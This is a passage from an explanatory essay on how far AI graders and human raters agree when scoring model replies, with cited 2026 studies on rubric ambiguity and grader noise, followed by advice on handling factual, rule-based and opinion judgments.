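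Some of the disagreement is a difference in severity. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes training runs in which GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model graded the same replies. A filter removed about a quarter of the 25,600 replies, and GPT-4o-mini had scored 99.6% of the removed replies higher than the DeepSeek model had. One rubric explicitly required the answer "motilin" and a mention of a related process in the gut, but the two graders penalised an incomplete explanation to different degrees. A developer can correct for a consistent difference in severity more easily than for a difference in how graders rank replies.

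Clearer rubrics can make AI graders agree with each other without bringing them closer to human ratings. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) split each rubric into clauses and found the ones on which five AI graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, disagreed most. An AI editor then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human labels. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

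On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the graders' agreement with each other from an alpha of 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting the random ones made almost no difference. But the graders' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

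Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor could not know which interpretation of an unclear clause the human raters had used, so it could pick one that all the graders would follow but the raters had not used. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small number of human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean. The editor and three of the five graders were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured wording that these graders read alike. The medical test was also weak, because the edits affected only 15% of the items.

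AI graders may also agree on one interpretation where qualified people are divided between two. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI models the same 15 exam answers to grade, with the official grading rules and a model answer for each question. The examiners and the AI models gave similar scores on ten of the answers.

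The other five answered a question about the authority of company directors. Some of them reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 with good reasoning and at most 1 with unusable reasoning, but the rules don't specify which applies when a key citation is missing. Two examiners gave scores between 6 and 8, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the AI graders, 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, three scored in between, and one came close to the strict examiner's scores but didn't match them consistently.

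The examiners' alpha across all 15 answers was 0.36, compared with 0.77 for a panel of three leading AI models. The rules didn't settle the disputed cases, and the AI graders agreed because nearly all of them filled the gap in the same way. Their higher alpha therefore doesn't show that they applied the rules better. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers often choose an AI grader for its agreement with a human panel, which favours the majority's interpretation from the start. The study can't show how common the strict interpretation is, since its evidence comes from one examiner and one question.

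Human raters may also share conventions that nobody wrote into the rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that AI graders came closest to human labels when the rubric described something visible in the text. When the meaning of a score seemed to depend on what raters knew about the wider set of texts, the AI graders all differed from the human labels in the same direction. For example, people who rate essays by learners of English may compare each essay with other learners' work, while an AI grader may take the description of the top score literally. The AI graders' similar training or a tendency to avoid top marks could also explain the pattern.

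Noise is easier to measure in an AI grader than in human raters, because a developer can repeat the AI's ratings cheaply. When Han and Kim ran their graders several times on the news summaries under the original rubric, Claude Haiku 4.5's score changed in 2% of comparisons between runs and GPT-6 Luna's in 25%. But a grader that gives the same score every time may still be using a definition that the developer didn't intend, and adding more graders that interpret the rubric the same way won't reveal it.

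### Which remedy suits which target

When raters are judging a matter of fact, they need the same question and enough knowledge to answer it. Discussion is useful because one rater can show another the evidence, and the adjudicator should be able to check the answer. Disagreement among raters, or a wide spread in a reward model's predictions, can show which items need checking. The jury doesn't need a particular mix of views, because the correct answer to a factual question, such as the boiling point of ethanol, is the same whoever is asked.

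Detailed guidelines and scored examples suit a developer who wants raters to apply a rule. Whoever is responsible for the rule should settle disputes, and a procedure like Revolt can find cases the rule doesn't cover. AI graders may do much of this work if the developer tests them against its own rulings, including those on borderline cases, rather than relying on the graders' agreement with each other.

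If a developer wants to know the spread of opinion, training raters to a standard would defeat the purpose. The developer should instead recruit raters who resemble the population, keep every label, and use a jury or a distribution if the system has to act on the results. But even an opinion survey needs some shared definitions. Some of the DICES raters judged the chatbot's last reply and others judged the whole conversation, so their combined labels don't show what people thought of either. A developer can specify what raters are judging, and for which user, while letting them decide what counts as good.

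One reply can involve all three targets. Suppose a chatbot tells a worried tenant that a small-claims court can hear a dispute over a deposit. That claim is factual, and its truth depends on where the tenant lives. The developer can set a rule on whether the chatbot may give legal advice without asking for a location. Whether the advice would help is a matter of opinion, and tenants are the people to ask. A developer who asks only "Is this reply helpful?" gets one label for all three and can't tell which one the rater was judging.
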